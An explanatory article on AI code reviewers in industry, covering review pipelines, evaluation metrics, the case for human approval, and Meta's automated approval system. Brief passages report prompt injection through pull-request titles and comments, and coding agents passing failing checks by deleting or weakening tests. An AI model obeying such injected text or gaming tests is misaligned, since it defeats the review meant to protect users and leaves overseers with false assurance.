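# Language models as code reviewers in industry: benefits, risks and human oversight

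## What code review is for and how a language model takes part in it

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program, usually before the change reaches users. For decades the reviewer was a colleague. Software companies now also use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to read proposed changes, comment on them and, at some companies, approve them. Engineers disagree about how large a role the models should have. Some want a person to review every change. Others would let software approve the changes least likely to do harm, as Meta does, and some would end mandatory human review altogether.

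### One change, from submission to merge

Take an online shop that wants to waive its delivery fee on orders of 50 euros or more. A developer edits the function that computes the fee, about a dozen lines, and submits the edit as a pull request: a proposed change to the shared codebase. It carries a title, a short description of the reason, and a diff, which is the list of lines added and removed. (Meta's engineers use "diff" for the whole pull request.)

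First, a server builds the program, runs its tests and checks the formatting. Developers call this continuous integration, and a failure normally stops the change. Then a colleague reads the diff and leaves four comments. The condition in the code is "more than 50", so a customer whose order is exactly 50 euros still pays for delivery. The figure 50 would be better in a settings file than in the middle of a function. One variable has a misleading name. The refund code, in a file the author never opened, pays back the standard delivery fee on every cancelled order, so the shop would now refund a fee that some customers never paid.

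The author fixes all four, the checks run again, the colleague approves, and the author merges the change, which makes it part of the shared codebase (at Meta, the change "lands"). The shop releases it that afternoon. If customers complain, someone can revert it, which undoes the merge. Much of the time in this process is spent waiting. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where many teams host their code, now reports to its business customers how long changes take from ready to first review, from first review to final review, and from final review to merge (*Usage metrics API adds pull request review stages*, 2026).

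Two of the colleague's four comments caught defects, which most people would name first as the purpose of review. The other two, about the settings file and the variable name, were improvements that will make the function easier for the next person to edit. The author also learned from the refund comment that fees and refunds depend on each other, and the colleague learned that the fee rule had changed. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) lists this transfer of knowledge among the aims of review, along with detecting defects, enforcing coding standards and mentoring junior developers. Review also spreads ownership. Two people now understand the delivery code and have put their names to it, so either can repair it when the other is on holiday.

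Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, reduces the list to two jobs. One is finding and fixing problems before they ship, and the other is building a shared understanding of the code across the team. (Claude Code is a coding tool from the AI company Anthropic.) A model reviewer can do the first job without fully doing the second. The author can learn as much about refunds from a model's comment as from a colleague's, but the model's review doesn't leave a second person on the team who knows about them.

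### What came before

Code review was once done in meetings. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM prescribed formal inspections, with assigned roles, a moderator and a follow-up, and reported that they could catch up to 80 percent of errors before testing began. Kamalı and colleagues recount that a later study found inspectors spotted most defects while preparing alone, before the meeting, and that open-source projects such as the Linux kernel reviewed code by email. Google introduced a web tool for review, Mondrian, in 2006, and GitHub introduced pull requests in 2008. Review tools then began to show results from static analyzers, which search code for known error patterns without running it. When Google added an analyzer called FindBugs to its review process, developers resolved more than 1,000 of the issues it flagged. Such analyzers can flag a likely crash but cannot suggest a simpler design.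 Researchers next trained neural networks on past reviews to produce the comments or edits a human reviewer might have made.

Past comments are an imperfect standard, though. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* that they include nitpicks that programmers accept for social reasons and omit valid points that no reviewer raised. Large language models depend less on past comments, because a general model can discuss a change in open-ended terms. There is also now more reason to use them for review, because coding agents, AI systems that write and submit changes themselves, produce code faster than colleagues can read it. According to Wang, the number of changes merged per day in Anthropic's main repository rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September.

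### From the diff to the posted comment

An AI reviewer is a system that uses a large language model to comment on a pull request or judge whether the team may merge it. Most products follow the same basic steps.

The reviewer starts with the diff, the title and the description, which states what the author meant to do. The reviewer can't tell from the shop's code that an order of exactly 50 euros should ship free, but can tell from the words "50 euros or more" in the description. Because the reviewer relies on the description, a wrong one can be misleading. Yang and colleagues found cases in which AI reviewers trusted a misleading description or code comment and missed the bug.

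The system next collects context from outside the changed lines: the rest of the file, the functions that call the changed one, and the team's written rules. The dozen changed lines show the "more than 50" mistake but not the refund problem. In *GPT-6 Astra in code review*, written for CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, Thorelli and Al-Hossami (2026) say that some of the hardest work in review lies outside the changed lines, since a change can look right in isolation and still break something elsewhere. The code that breaks may even belong to a different project. On November 17, GitHub's notice *Copilot code review* (2026) announced a preview in which the company's own AI reviewer can also read related public repositories.

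The model uses this material to draft candidate findings, each reporting one problem. In the product that Anthropic's *Code Review* documents, several AI agents work on the change in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem, such as logic errors or security holes. Many candidates are wrong at this stage. A separate verification step checks each one against what the code actually does and tries to remove false positives, which report problems that don't exist. The system then merges duplicates and ranks the remaining findings by severity, separating important findings, minor ones that developers call nits, and bugs that existed before the change.

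Teams can tune the filter through a file of plain-language instructions. Anthropic suggests rules such as reporting at most five minor issues per review, or requiring any claim about the code's behavior to cite a file and line. The remaining findings appear as comments on the relevant lines, each with a collapsible explanation of why the system flagged it. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25. Developers can rate each comment with a thumbs up or down, and Anthropic uses the counts to adjust the reviewer.

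### A single call or an agent

The simplest way to build such a system is to paste the diff and some surrounding code into a prompt and have the model answer once. *Grounded AI for Code Review* (Mandal and Jiang, 2025) describes a careful version of this design at the chipmaker AMD. When a developer opens or updates a pull request, a program fetches the code, builds it and runs a conventional static analyzer, in the main case against MISRA, a set of safety rules for C and C++. The program drops every warning outside the changed lines. For each remaining warning, it sends the model the enclosing function, the names of the functions directly connected to it and the text of the rule, with an instruction not to speculate beyond the snippet. The system posts the model's explanation and advice on a fix as a comment, or posts nothing if the call fails.

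This is fast and needs little hardware. In AMD's offline test, the build and answer together took a median of 59.8 seconds, with the model running on one graphics processor. But the model only explains what the analyzer has flagged. No MISRA rule covers delivery refunds, so this method would miss the shop's refund bug.

An agent works in turns instead. The model requests a file or a search, ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next request, until it writes the review. On the shop's pull request, an agent could search for every use of the delivery fee, open the refund file and find the mismatch. It may also be able to run code. GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026) announced in September that the company's reviewer could now run builds, tests and short scripts to check the code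 under review. GitHub reported more high-severity findings and fewer nitpicks in its experiments with the change, but gave no figures.

Yang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft gave review agents a copy of each repository to explore and logged what they did. The agents spent most of their turns reading and searching. Claude Opus 5, the model that found the most bugs in their tests, executed code in 9.7 percent of its turns, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.9 percent. Half of the Opus 5 runs had ended by turn 35, and half of the GPT-5.6 Sol runs by turn 17. Developers should therefore not assume that an AI reviewer ran the tests just because it was able to.

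Makers of review tools now often use several agents or models per review. Copilot's middle setting, Balanced, uses three reviewer models and another that combines their findings, according to GitHub's notice *Copilot code review* (November 6, 2026). Whether this is worth the money seems to depend on what it replaces. When GitHub replaced a single agent with a group in its lightest setting, the cost of a review fell by about 8 percent and developers addressed 47 percent more high-severity comments per review. Yang and colleagues found that multi-agent set-ups improved bug detection by 4.7 percent but cost 5.55 times as much. Prompting a single agent to explore further improved it by up to 5.8 percent and cost a tenth more.

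### Assistant, bot and gate

A team can use the same model, with the same findings, in quite different roles in its process. The role affects who sees a mistake and what consequences the mistake has.

An AI reviewer used as an *assistant* runs only when someone asks it to. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes a command, `/code-review`, that a developer types in a private session. Osmani recommends it mainly to authors, for cleaning up a change before anyone else sees it, but a human reviewer can also give it the number of a colleague's pull request and read the findings before deciding what to raise. The findings stay private unless the user adds an option to post them, and until then a false positive wastes a few minutes of one person's time.

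As a *bot*, the AI reviewer comments on every pull request in a repository, whether or not anyone asked for a review. The attraction is coverage. Anthropic's March 2026 launch post, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, reported that the share of the company's own pull requests receiving substantive review comments had risen from 16 to 54 percent. According to Anthropic's documentation, the bot's result on the pull request page is always neutral, so it neither approves nor blocks a change. A review that crashes doesn't block the change either. False positives are a bigger problem with a bot than with an assistant, because every author has to deal with them.

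An AI reviewer can influence human reviewers even when its own assessment does not count as an approval. Since September 2026, every Copilot review has included an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) specifies that the assessment alone does not count toward the merge requirements. The human reviewer still sees it, which could lead to over-reliance, where a person accepts an AI reviewer's verdict without the checking it needs.

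An AI reviewer acts as a *gate* when its output helps determine whether a change merges. A team can let its findings *block* a merge, as the Claude Code team does. This adds a check, but a false positive holds up good code. A team can also let the reviewer *approve* changes. If its approval replaces a person's, a missed bug may reach users without anyone having read the change.

Approval by software became an ordinary product feature in the autumn of 2026. On September 1, GitHub let administrators allow Copilot's approvals to count toward a repository's required number. The option is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain file paths, and an approval lapses when the author pushes new code, as a human's would. Anthropic's launch post for its own reviewer in March had promised that it would not approve pull requests, saying "that's still a human call". By November 23, Anthropic's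 *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) described Claude Approvals, a test version of an agent that approves routine changes if the team's policy file allows it. The policy can also require human approval for particular kinds of change. The shop might let the agent approve edits to its help pages but require a person to approve anything that touches payments.

Claude Ship also includes an agent, PR Steward, that fixes the change after the review. It responds to failed checks and to comments from people and software, but it cannot approve or merge the change. A team that turns on every part of Claude Ship and writes its code with Claude can have one company's models write, review, fix and approve a change.

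GitHub's November 17 notice announced a setting called Adaptive, which estimates the complexity and risk of each pull request and chooses a light, medium or deep review accordingly. A model makes that estimate, so a dangerous change that looks routine, such as a dozen lines about delivery fees, could get only a light review.

### How to measure a reviewer

Suppose an AI reviewer examines one large pull request that contains 15 real bugs. It posts 20 findings, ranked by severity. Twelve are correct, including four of the top five, and each of the twelve is about a different bug. Developers change the code in response to eight findings, all of them correct.

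| Measure | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of findings that are correct | 12 of 20, or 60% |
| Recall at 5 | Share of known bugs that appear among the top 5 findings | 4 of 15, or 27% |
| Recall at 20 | The same for the top 20 | 12 of 15, or 80% |
| Adoption rate | Share of findings that lead to a change in the code | 8 of 20, or 40% |
| Escaped bugs | Bugs that pass review and come to light after the merge | At most 7 |
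| Reverts | Merged changes that someone undoes | 1 if the team undoes the merge, otherwise 0 |

All of these concern defects. None of them registers whether a second person on the team came to understand the code.

*Precision* doesn't account for bugs the reviewer missed. A system that posted a single correct finding would score 100 percent even if it missed 14 other bugs. The effort setting in Anthropic's command controls this tradeoff. Osmani explains that the lowest level shows the developer only the highest-confidence findings, and higher levels add less certain ones. Precision also weights all findings equally, whether they concern a misspelled label or a leaked password.

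*Recall at k* has the opposite gap, because false positives among the findings do not lower it. The cut-off k reflects the assumption that a busy developer reads, say, five comments and skims the rest. It also limits the possible score. If a pull request has 15 bugs, no reviewer can score above 5 out of 15 at k = 5. Yang and colleagues avoid this limit by testing for one known bug per pull request, so their figures can reach 100 percent and are not comparable with the 27 percent in the table. A larger difficulty is that their known bugs are ones that human reviewers caught before the merge or that people reported and fixed afterwards. An AI reviewer would get no credit for finding a bug that no human had noticed.

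The *adoption rate* measures what developers did, which may differ from what they should have done. In the example, four correct findings led to no changes. In other cases, a developer may apply a pointless suggestion because that is quicker than arguing. Some studies count adopted comments, while others count adopted edits. GitHub's 47 percent refers to the *number* of addressed comments per review, which a reviewer can raise by posting more comments, even if the share addressed stays flat or falls. The measure also loses much of its meaning when an agent does the adopting. The `/ship` command, which Osmani also describes, runs a review and then fixes the findings the model judges valid, so a high adoption rate shows that the model rated most of its own findings as valid.

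*Escaped bugs* come closest to what a company cares about. In the example, seven bugs remain after the AI review. The AI reviewer missed three, and developers ignored the other four after it reported them, so the total includes human failures as well as the software's. A human reviewer might still catch a few. The rest are counted only if somebody later finds them, which can take months and depends on how heavily people use the feature. Tracing a bug back to the change that caused it is also error-prone. The usual method attributes the bug to whichever pull request last touched the faulty lines, even if it only tidied them. When Yang and colleagues used a model to screen 1,168 such attributions, 736 remained.

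Reverts are easy to count, and so are production incidents, which are failures in live software that someone has traced to a merged change. Neither count includes bugs that a team simply fixes with a further change, and some reverts have nothing to do with a bug. The share of changes reverted can also fall while the number of reverts rises. Wang reports that between June and September 2026 the Claude Code team more than doubled its merged pull requests while the share it reverted fell by more than 40 percent. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40 percent, the team would have reverted about 20 percent more changes in September than in June. The fall in the share can't be credited to the AI reviewer alone, since the team also tests changes on Anthropic's own staff and releases them gradually.

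## The case for a human reviewer on every change

People who hold this view argue that a named developer must understand and approve each change before it merges, however small it is and whoever or whatever wrote it. They are content for a model to comment on every pull request, explain the diff and even block a merge, but they object to its approval replacing a person's. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, advises teams in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* to "treat AI as a tool, not a colleague". Kamalı and colleagues want agents to do much of the review work but leave the decision to merge to people alone.

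Coding agents have split this view into two versions, one requiring that at least one person know each change and the other requiring two. When developers wrote their own code, a required review meant that both the author and the reviewer knew the change. Now a developer can have an agent write the code and then review it themselves, in which case only one person has read it. Some of the arguments for human review still apply in that case, but others depend on a second person knowing the change.

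### Responsibility when software fails

When a merged change charges customers twice or exposes their data, someone has to explain what happened, repair it and sometimes answer to a court or regulator. Nobody can hold a model to account for the failure. When Dorner, Bauer and colleagues (2025) asked developers about the future of review in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, some gave legal exposure and organizational responsibility as reasons people would keep reviewing AI-generated code. OWASP assigns responsibility to the developer who accepts and commits the code, and rejects "the AI wrote it" as an excuse.

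Kamalı and colleagues describe a case in which an AI reviewer produces a confident but misleading security report, a developer relies on it and approves the change, and a breach follows. Liability is hard to assign because the developer, the company and the maker of the model all contributed. Kamalı and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands", a phrase from earlier work on AI governance, and propose that agents prepare the material and people make the decision. But a person made the decision in their example, and the breach still happened. Requiring approval gives investigators someone to question, but it doesn't make the code correct, and the company still has to answer to its customers whoever approved the change.

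A more ambitious argument is that people take more care when they know they will have to answer to each other. Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025), in *Accountability in Code Review*, interviewed 16 software engineers and then ran focus groups that reviewed code first among peers and then with a language model. The engineers traced their sense of accountability to personal standards, professional integrity, pride in their code and concern for their reputation. Once a peer review began, the group came to share this individual accountability for the quality of the code. The language model disrupted that process, because engineers can't be accountable to a model in the way they are to a colleague who will later ask them for a review.

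Alami's follow-up, *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), is somewhat more favorable to AI review. Engineers still felt accountable when a model reviewed their code, but to their own professional standards rather than their peers. That may be enough for a conscientious engineer, but less so for one who mainly fears looking careless in front of colleagues. Both studies are qualitative, based on what engineers felt and said. It is still unknown whether weaker collective accountability lets more bugs through.

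### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Suppose the online shop's finance team agreed in a meeting that business customers would keep paying for delivery, but nobody wrote this down. A colleague who was at the meeting would see that the new 50-euro rule breaks the agreement by giving those customers free delivery. An AI reviewer would not learn about the agreement even if it read the entire codebase.

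*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) examines how code review is changing at Microsoft, using interviews with 24 developers, most with heavy review loads, and 2,590 survey responses from July and August 2026. Interviewees reported that AI tools often miss context in very large codebases and in old ones, where some patterns are out of date. One interviewee worked in repositories of 22,000 to 25,000 projects. Another described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke the way people view their mail nearly all of the time. The team noticed only after the merge, so any human review the change had received missed the problem too.

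Human reviewers seem to be moving toward questions that depend on this kind of knowledge. In the survey, 71 percent agreed that their reviewing had shifted to higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14 percent disagreed. Fifty-six percent said they now spend more effort checking that a pull request addresses the right problem.

Teams can write the requirements down, and each rule they record makes this argument a little weaker. Newman and colleagues found that documenting implicit knowledge for AI tools was among the strategies developers considered most helpful. But some of what reviewers contribute can't be written down. GitHub, which now sells AI approvals, concluded from its own interviews with developers that a model can inform people about trade-offs but that "someone has to make the call" according to the organization's goals and standards. Someone has to decide, for example,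 whether the shop should give up some fee income to keep its rules simple. Correcting a typo on a help page involves no such decision, so the argument gives little reason for a person to review changes like that.

### Separation of duties

Accountants don't let the person who enters an invoice also approve the payment. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) applies the same principle to software that handles card data. It separates roles to catch errors and to make theft harder to hide, since two people would have to collude. A developer who wanted to send refunds to a private account would have to get the code past a colleague.

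An AI reviewer adds a second check, but a dishonest developer doesn't need to recruit a second person to get past it. OWASP warns that an attacker can hide instructions in the title, description or comments of a pull request, and that a model reading the text may follow them. A dishonest developer could also run the same AI reviewer in private and rewrite a harmful change until it passes, while trying that with a colleague would attract attention.

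A model that misinterprets a requirement may write the wrong code and then write a test that the code passes. OWASP says that tests from the agent that wrote the code provide "no independent assurance", and lists the ways agents get a failing check to pass: deleting the test, weakening what it asserts, or replacing the component under test with a stand-in. If the same model also reviews the change, it may repeat the same error. Using a different company's model should help, though two models can miss the same errors.

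Separation of duties is meant to prevent one person from controlling a change from start to finish. A developer who prompts an agent and then approves its output has that control, so this argument requires the stronger version of the rule, in which someone else must review the change.

### A team that knows its own code

Some developers rely on review to keep up with the rest of the system. One Microsoft interviewee had built a review agent but was reluctant to let it run unattended every day, because reviewing was "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product". This matters more when agents write the code, since the developer who submits a change may not understand it either. In the survey, 24 percent of respondents said that at least half the time they dealt with an author who couldn't explain or justify a change.

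Reviewers also used to know whose code they were reading. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) points out that colleagues can learn a human author's strengths and weaknesses, while a model's competence is uneven and partly random. A Microsoft interviewee complained that every pull request now needs as much scrutiny as an intern's once did.

The evidence that review still spreads knowledge is mixed. Newman and colleagues asked whether review had become less valuable for maintaining an understanding of the codebase, and 43 percent of respondents agreed while 38 percent disagreed. Half said it had become less valuable for learning new coding approaches, and most felt that it offered fewer chances for mentoring. A team could share knowledge by other means, such as discussing designs before anyone writes code. But respondents tended to say that code authors now discuss designs with them less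 in advance, so for some teams the pull request may be the first time a second person hears of a change.

### What OWASP, Debian and the payment-card rules require

Newman and colleagues cite OWASP and Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used Linux operating system, as requiring human review of all pull requests, but both organizations ask for less in their own documents.

OWASP's rule covers only AI-generated code. Every such change needs a human owner, who is responsible for its correctness, security and maintenance, and a developer must explicitly approve it before the merge. Approval means that the developer has reviewed and understood the change. OWASP also wants a record of who approved what and which model wrote it, and it doesn't accept AI approval as a substitute for human review. It doesn't require the approver to be someone other than the developer who used the agent.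 It recommends naming specific reviewers only for certain sensitive files, such as deployment scripts.

Debian's developers settled their AI policy by a vote in August 2026 (*General Resolution*, 2026). The winning text neither endorses nor prohibits generative AI. Contributors are expected to "understand, review, test" and, where appropriate, modify AI output before they submit it, and they remain responsible for the result. The policy does not require a second reader. It beat its closest rival, a proposal to ask contributors to disclose substantial AI use, by 203 votes to 148. A proposed ban on AI-assisted contributions lost to "none of the above", 144 to 257.

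Payment-card rules are more binding on companies, since they apply to any business that writes its own software for handling card data. PCI DSS requires a review of such software before release, and the review may be manual, automated or both. For manual reviews only, the reviewer must know secure coding and must not be the author, and management must approve the result. The person approving it must have formal responsibility for releases and be neither the author nor the reviewer, so a manual review involves at least three people.

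A company that relies on automated review alone appears to be exempt from those conditions. The requirement doesn't specify whether a language model counts as an automated process, and an auditor might object. Other parts of the standard would still apply. The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0*, a compliance reference, summarizes one that requires documented approval from authorized parties for every change to a live system. Another requires companies to separate roles so that they deploy only reviewed and approved changes. Neither requires the person who approves a release to read the code.

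The council has been stricter about its own auditors. Its guidelines *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) allow AI to analyze data and review documents but not to act as the assessor, and a human remains ultimately responsible. Because the guidelines apply to compliance assessors, they are at most a hint of how the council would regard an AI code reviewer.

Most open-source projects still have no explicit AI policy. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a count that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. About 87 of those repositories (74 percent) required human involvement.

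### Approval without reading

A company can require approval for every change, but it is harder to make reviewers read the code. At Microsoft, 41 percent of respondents felt pressure to review faster at least half the time, and 35 percent said that at least half the time their review was less thorough than they wanted. One interviewee said that "people are in a rush" and that authors want an approval, not a review. Another said that many colleagues rubber-stamp pull requests. If so, those approvals record the names of people who neither checked the code nor learned anything about it.

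*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that, in public GitHub data, the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent by early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. For 40.1 percent of agent-written pull requests, however, the only person to examine the change was the developer who had invoked the agent; the equivalent figure for human-written ones was 21.5 percent. Whether agents' work gets independent review more or less often than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author. The paper also cites a study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time, so more changes may be getting a human reviewer while each gets less attention.

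The quantity of code is another obstacle. Anthropic's main repository now takes in 30,000 changes per day. If a person spent ten minutes on each, reviewing them would take 25,000 hours in a five-day week. The median developer in the Microsoft survey reviews for 6 to 10 hours a week, so at 8 hours each, Anthropic would need more than 3,000 reviewers.

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, recruited through open-source projects and LinkedIn. Of these, 78 percent had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests, and 77.8 percent reported an increase in pull requests needing review since such changes became common in their projects. Respondents did not reject AI-written code on principle. They were willing to spend time on a pull request if it was limited in scope, gave a reason that made sense for the project and came with evidence beyond passing automated checks.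 They also wanted a contributor who answered questions and someone who would maintain the code after it merged. When these are missing, the reviewer has to supply them, and the researchers call this extra work "reviewability debt". Participants chose to take part and described their own behavior, so the survey is better evidence of what reviewers want than of what they do.

In reply, defenders of mandatory review draw on findings like these to argue that authors should take back part of the work by shrinking, testing and explaining a change before requesting a review. In the Microsoft study, the strategy developers ranked highest was for the author to go through the change with an AI reviewer first. One interviewee said the current arrangement puts more responsibility on reviewers and "zero responsibility on the authors".

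They would also treat reviewing as real work. Newman and colleagues recommend that companies count it in performance evaluations. PCI DSS calls code review tiring and advises companies to keep reviews small and monitor reviewers' workload. Both replies address rubber-stamping, because a reviewer with time and a well-explained change has less reason to approve it unread. They could considerably increase the number of changes a team can review, but probably not enough for a repository that takes in tens of thousands a day.

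The only consistent reply in that case is to merge less. The supporters of Debian's failed ban took this position, writing that the project was "not here to generate as much code as possible". A volunteer project that values stability can accept this, but for a company it means slower releases. Meta, where the volume of code has also grown quickly, has decided that the delay is not worth it for its least risky changes.

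## The case for letting software approve low-risk changes, as Meta does

Meta used to require human review too. On its engineering blog, Meta (2022) wrote that "every diff must be reviewed, without exception". The company has since let software review and merge more than 330,000 changes.

People who favor this approach think that careful human attention is the scarcest resource in software development, and that a company wastes it by giving every change the same review. They would have software sort changes by risk and approve the safest ones, leaving people more time for the rest. *Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) describes such a system at Rewind, which backs up other companies' data. Before Rewind built it, senior engineers had to divide their attention between typo fixes that didn't need a senior engineer and changes to the barrier between one customer's data and another's,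 which needed more than one.

A change's risk has little to do with its size. North gives the example of a twelve-line edit that adds an index to a database table with fifty million rows, which can lock the table and take the service down. A three-thousand-line change that regenerates routine code from a template may be harmless. Wang makes the related argument, about the Claude Code team, that whether a person has read the code is an imprecise proxy for what could go wrong with it.

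Supporters also doubt that reviewing simple changes achieves much. The web-hosting company Vercel reports in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* that, before it changed its rules, people approved more than half of the pull requests in its largest codebase without comment, and 18 percent in under five minutes. Vercel calls this "theater", which may be too harsh, since a reviewer who reads a correct change closely also has nothing to comment on.

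### More code than Meta can review

Meta's stated reason for automating approval is the growing volume of code to review. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report that the amount of code in each change merged by a person grew by 105.9 percent in a year. The number of changes per developer rose by 51 percent, and they attribute more than 80 percent of that rise to coding agents. If both figures describe the same changes, the average developer submitted about three times as much code as a year earlier. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, although Adams and colleagues don't say by how much, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

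Some of the new code comes from RACER, a Meta tool that uses an AI agent for routine chores. A developer might ask it to delete unused code or move a program to a newer framework. Each kind of chore has a runbook, a saved prompt with instructions and limits. At the time of the study, RACER was merging about 3,000 changes a week, 59 percent of them without human revision. Automating changes like these is easiest to justify because they are numerous, repetitive and similar to earlier ones whose results Meta already knows.

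### How Meta estimates risk

Meta's system depends on a risk score, a model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause a production incident. The company first built the score to relax its code freezes, the periods around events such as Black Friday when developers could not merge anything. Meta (2025) reported that during one partner event in 2024, developers merged more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, and that these changes had minimal effect on live products.

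The version Meta used in 2024 was a statistical formula with about a dozen inputs, including the number of files in the change, the author's experience and whether the same file had been involved in an earlier incident. It couldn't read the code, so it might flag a change that only added a comment to a risky file. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, tested language models as a replacement. They started from 855,282 past changes, 1,981 of which had caused incidents, and trained each model to answer 1 for a change that caused an incident and 0 otherwise. The model reads the title, the author's test plan and the code. The probability it gives to the answer 1 is the risk score.

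The labels in this training data are better than most because experts at Meta trace each incident by hand to the change responsible, instead of assuming that the last change to the faulty lines was the cause.

Meta converts the score to a percentile. At thresholds of P5, P20 and P50, the safest 5, 20 and 50 percent of changes qualify for automatic approval. A percentile only ranks changes against each other, so the threshold doesn't limit how risky an approved change can be. If coding agents made every change more dangerous and Meta recalculated the percentiles, P50 would still let through the safest half.

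### How a change gets through RADAR

The full system is called RADAR, for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review. Each change has to pass a series of checks, and any change that fails one goes to a human reviewer.

RADAR first identifies who or what wrote the change, which determines the checks that follow. Regardless of the author, RADAR cannot approve open-source code, code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (an American law on companies' financial reporting) or code that requires additional reviews under Meta's other rules. The change's risk score must then fall below the threshold for that kind of author.

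An AI reviewer then reads the code and sorts each part of the change into categories. Safe signals include removing dead code, adding tests or log messages, editing comments, and refactoring (reorganizing code without altering what it does). Risk signals include bugs, security holes, slower performance, large structural changes, and code that would take a lot of effort to review. The AI reviewer may accept a change only if every part is in a safe category, there are no risk signals, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. The change must also pass conventional automated checks, such as builds and tests. Adams and colleagues don't report how often a confidence of 8 is justified.

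*Changes written by software* can merge without any human review, and RADAR treats three kinds differently. When a script makes the same mechanical edit everywhere, such as renaming a function, people approve the script once, and its changes then skip both the risk score and the AI reviewer. If a script uses a language model, its output varies, so each change goes through all the checks. A RACER runbook also needs a clean record over the previous 60 days: no incidents, few reverts, few rejections by people, and enough merged changes to judge by. Meta limits how many changes a runbook may merge per day, with a limit of up to 2,000 for the most trusted, and permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents.

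After approval, a bot's change waits for a set period in which a person can still reject it. Adams and colleagues don't say how long the period is or how often anyone rejects a change during it. RADAR now reviews up to 25,000 changes a day, so people seem unlikely to look at most of them.

*Changes written by people* face a stricter risk threshold and go through two stages. The author must have a suitable job or a record of recent changes, and must belong to an on-call rotation, the schedule of engineers who respond when software fails. If the change passes the first stage, the author may merge it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards. RADAR then applies stricter criteria, which the paper doesn't list, and a change that meets them needs no human review. The author can always choose to wait for human review.

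| Author of the change | Vetting in advance | Default risk threshold | AI review of each change | Human reviewer's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Approval of the script | None | No | None for individual changes |
| Script using a language model | Review of its configuration | P20 | Yes | Can reject before the merge |
| RACER runbook | 60-day record and daily cap | P20, or P50 for trusted runbooks | Yes | Can reject before the merge |
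| Person | Job or track record, on-call rotation | P5 | Yes | Reviews after the merge, or not at all |

Divisions of the company can set their own thresholds. One effectively switches off the risk score for bots and relies on the AI reviewer.

If the online shop used RADAR, the new delivery-fee rule should go to a person because it changes how the business works, while a corrected typo on a help page should merge automatically. A harder case would be a change that looks like tidying, such as moving the fee calculation into a shared function. If the refund code also calls that function and expects the old result, the change alters how much customers get back. The system's safety depends on the AI reviewer detecting such side effects.

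### The reported results

By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents. Their median review time, including the wait for review, was 35 percent lower than for changes that people reviewed.

Both safety figures are based on all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it did not merge. Some of those may never have been merged, and an unmerged change can't cause an incident. If every incident and revert came from a change that RADAR merged, the incident rate per merged change would be about one thirty-first of the comparison rate instead of one fiftieth, and the revert rate would be just over half instead of one third. The comparison group may also contain unmerged changes, which would partly offset these differences.

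Adams and colleagues also say that RADAR cut the median time from submission to closing by "over 330%". This can't be literally true, because a 100 percent cut would bring the time to zero. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, takes it to mean that changes closed 3.3 times as fast, a cut of roughly 70 percent. It could also mean that human-reviewed changes took 330 percent longer than RADAR's, which would be a cut of about 77 percent.

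Simple changes probably got faster reviews even when people reviewed every change, so not all of the time saved is due to RADAR. The marketing-software company Customer.io has a similar system and makes a similar comparison. In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, it reports a median of 33 minutes for AI-approved changes, compared with 3.5 hours for all changes before the system was introduced. High-risk changes that the system sent to people took about a day.

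### How much of the safety record is selection

RADAR approves changes that a model has already identified as unlikely to cause trouble, so these changes should cause fewer incidents than others even if the AI reviewer contributes nothing.

Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with a setting that flags 10 percent of changes and catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. If a company merges 1,000 changes and 10 of them cause incidents, the score flags 100 changes, including 6 of those 10. The other 4 are among the 900 it doesn't flag.

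| | Changes | Incidents | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as risky | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| Not flagged | 900 | 4 | 0.44% |

The flagged changes are more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident as the other 900, even before anyone reviews them. A company could therefore approve all 900 unread and truthfully report that its automatically approved changes caused incidents at about one thirteenth the rate of the others.

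Abreu and colleagues tested their best model on 181,052 changes from one part of Meta, 305 of which had caused incidents. The half that the model rated safer contained 11.5 percent of those 305, about one eighth as many as the riskier half.

Neither calculation produces a figure as low as one fiftieth, so the AI reviewer may well be preventing some incidents. But RADAR has other filters that could account for the gap. It sets a much stricter threshold than P50 for most authors and excludes sensitive financial code. It also admits a runbook only after 60 days without an incident, which selects directly for the outcome the study measures.

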